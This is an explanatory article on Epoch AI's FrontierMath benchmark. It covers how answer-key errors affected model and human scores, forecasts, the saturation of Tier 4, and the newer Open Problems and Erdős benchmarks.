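GPT-5.5 scored 85% on Tiers 1–3 of version 2, whereas the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 52% on version 1. Removing five problems from these tiers could account for only about one point of the difference. The rest amounts to roughly 90 more correct answers. Epoch had corrected 123 problems in these tiers, so most of those corrections must have turned a wrong mark into a right one.

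Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presented version 2 as showing "a significant increase in AI math capabilities". For GPT-5.5, at least, most of the increase came from the grading, because the model had not changed since OpenAI released it in April.

The errors also change the meaning of an earlier finding. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that even repeated runs of every available model would level off below 70%. After allowing for the 10% of problems it assumed had errors, it took this as a sign that about a fifth were beyond current models. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a perfect mathematician would have scored little more than 67%.

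Whether another of Epoch's forecasts came true depended on the answer key. Epoch had projected that the best score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. The best score on version 1 was still 52%, but the best score on version 2 reached the projected level 18 days before the end of that period.

### What the errors do to the human comparison

Both o4-mini and the teams at MIT worked on version 1 problems. Epoch has not published revised scores for the teams or said whether it corrected or removed any of the 23 competition problems. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), as it stood on 17 November, gives only totals.

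At least one of the 23 problems is probably faulty. At the error rate for Tiers 1–3, a random set of 23 would include about ten faulty problems. The eight that teams solved are probably fine, because typically four or five teams gave the same answer as the answer key. Any faults are therefore more likely among the fifteen problems that neither the teams nor the model solved.

If six of those fifteen were faulty, in line with the rate for the whole benchmark, leaving them out would raise the average team's score from 19% to 26%, o4-mini-medium's from 22% to 29%, and the pooled teams' from 35% to 47%. All three scores would rise in the same proportion, so their order would stay the same.

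Correcting the answer key could change the ranking, because people and models both lose credit for correct answers when the key is wrong, and either side may have lost more. If every team gained credit for one more problem under a corrected key and the model gained none, the average team's score would rise to 23%, above the model's.

Faulty problems would also help explain why people and the model solved the same problems. If only 17 of the 23 were solvable, such an overlap would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the odds would be about 1 in 110 instead of 1 in 600.

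In one respect, errors hurt the teams more than the model. A team that spent an hour on a problem with a wrong answer key lost the points and had an hour less for other problems. The model worked on each problem separately, so a faulty one didn't affect its work on the others.

If Epoch kept the teams' answers, it could regrade them on the problems that were stated correctly. The other problems would need new attempts. Epoch can rerun a model at any time, but it would have to bring the mathematicians back to Cambridge, and some of them may have seen or discussed the problems by now.

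### Does the correction rescue the forecast?

GPT-5.5's results allow a rough estimate of how the models of late 2025 would do on the corrected problems. If the Pro variant can stand in for GPT-5.5 on version 1, its score rose by a factor of about 1.6 between the two versions. The same factor would raise GPT-5.2's score from 40% to about 65%, well above 50%, so the forecast might seem to have been right after all.

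But the 30–50% range is also based on answers marked with the old key. Raising it by the same factor gives roughly 50–80%, with GPT-5.2 again in the middle. The forecast would be right only if the competition problems had far fewer errors than the rest of the benchmark, so that the human range needed little adjustment. That is possible, since Epoch picked problems that needed less background or suited the participants, and some of these may have been easier to check, but sixteen of the competition problems came from Tier 3. The forecast is best counted as a near miss, since it got the direction right but the date was a few months too early.

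By June 2026, the adjustment hardly mattered, because GPT-5.5's 85% was above even the raised range. Anthropic's Fable 5 was at the top of Epoch's version 2 leaderboards. Anthropic has no special access to the problems, so its lead makes it hard to attribute the high scores to OpenAI's ownership of them.

### The last Tier 4 problem

The mathematicians who met in Berkeley in May 2025 had looked for problems that o4-mini could not solve. Newer models also scored low on Tier 4 for some months. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 2%, though network errors affected eight of its 48 problems. Gemini 3 Pro reached 19% in November, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record to 38% in March 2026. By then, models had solved 20 of the 48 private problems at least once.

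One of GPT-5.4 Pro's solutions was to a problem no model had solved before. It appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. A mathematician who did this would deserve credit for knowing the literature, but the solution would be weaker evidence of their reasoning ability, which Epoch had wanted to compare at MIT.

The next increase was much larger. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems in version 2. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI later changed several other results on the announcement page, but not this one.

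On 12 September, about sixteen months after the Berkeley meeting, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had yet solved, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning scores are now too close to the maximum to distinguish the strongest models.

### Why experts are hard to keep ahead

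In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), Epoch AI researcher Greg Burnham considers the usual recipe for reasoning tests obsolete because models have caught up on the tasks it produces. Designers had long used text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that a human expert could finish in a few hours and do better than AI. FrontierMath broadly fits this description. A new test has to give up at least one of these elements, which usually takes more time and money.

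One way to design a test on which experts stay ahead of AI systems is to use pictures. At a staff retreat, Epoch's team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. Informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour.

Longer tasks are another option, but a human baseline measured over several weeks would take far more of each participant's time than the afternoon at MIT did.

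A designer can also ask for answers that experts must judge. Burnham's example is the 2025 IMO, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. This would meet Matolcsi's objection to numerical answers, since the judges read whole proofs. Expert judging was practical there because the IMO had spent decades developing its marking and already had human contestants.

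The remaining option is to stop requiring that people can do the tasks. Epoch chose this for its next mathematics benchmarks.

### Problems nobody had solved

In January 2026, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of research problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and for which a computer can check proposed solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them in March. It made some new observations about one problem, but the problem's author had anticipated observations like these and thought them relatively uninteresting. Epoch released an expanded set in July.

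On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a second collection, made up of 68 unsolved problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still open. He wanted problems for which a person's solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

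Mathematicians had supplied the answers to the original FrontierMath, but they had solved none of the Erdős problems when the test began, so a model that solves even one has done something they had not. That does not make the model better than the mathematicians who might work on the problem next, especially if few people had tried it seriously.

Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and solved the other problem with a proof in 16 hours for $247. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. The further attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000, most of it spent on problems that Astra never solved.

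Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the announced AI solutions to open problems were not a systematic study of what AI can do, because AI companies had published their successes but little about how many problems they tried or how much they spent. Testing AI on a fixed list of problems with a fixed budget shows the failures as well.

The 3% is a strict measure, however, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long, while the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Much of that code proved a known result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

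According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, a much larger share than the 3% score. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. These solutions do not count towards any model's benchmark score, because they were not produced under Epoch's conditions.

### A sceptic's revised view

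In March 2025, the month of the MIT competition, Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician known for resisting hype about AI, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu. Litt gave him 3 to 1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Litt expected to lose.

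Litt did not expect models to become equally good at everything. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a January interview with him titled "AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time", where "jagged" means strong on some tasks and weak on others. By July 2026, he considered models superhuman at some mathematical tasks. Epoch found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.
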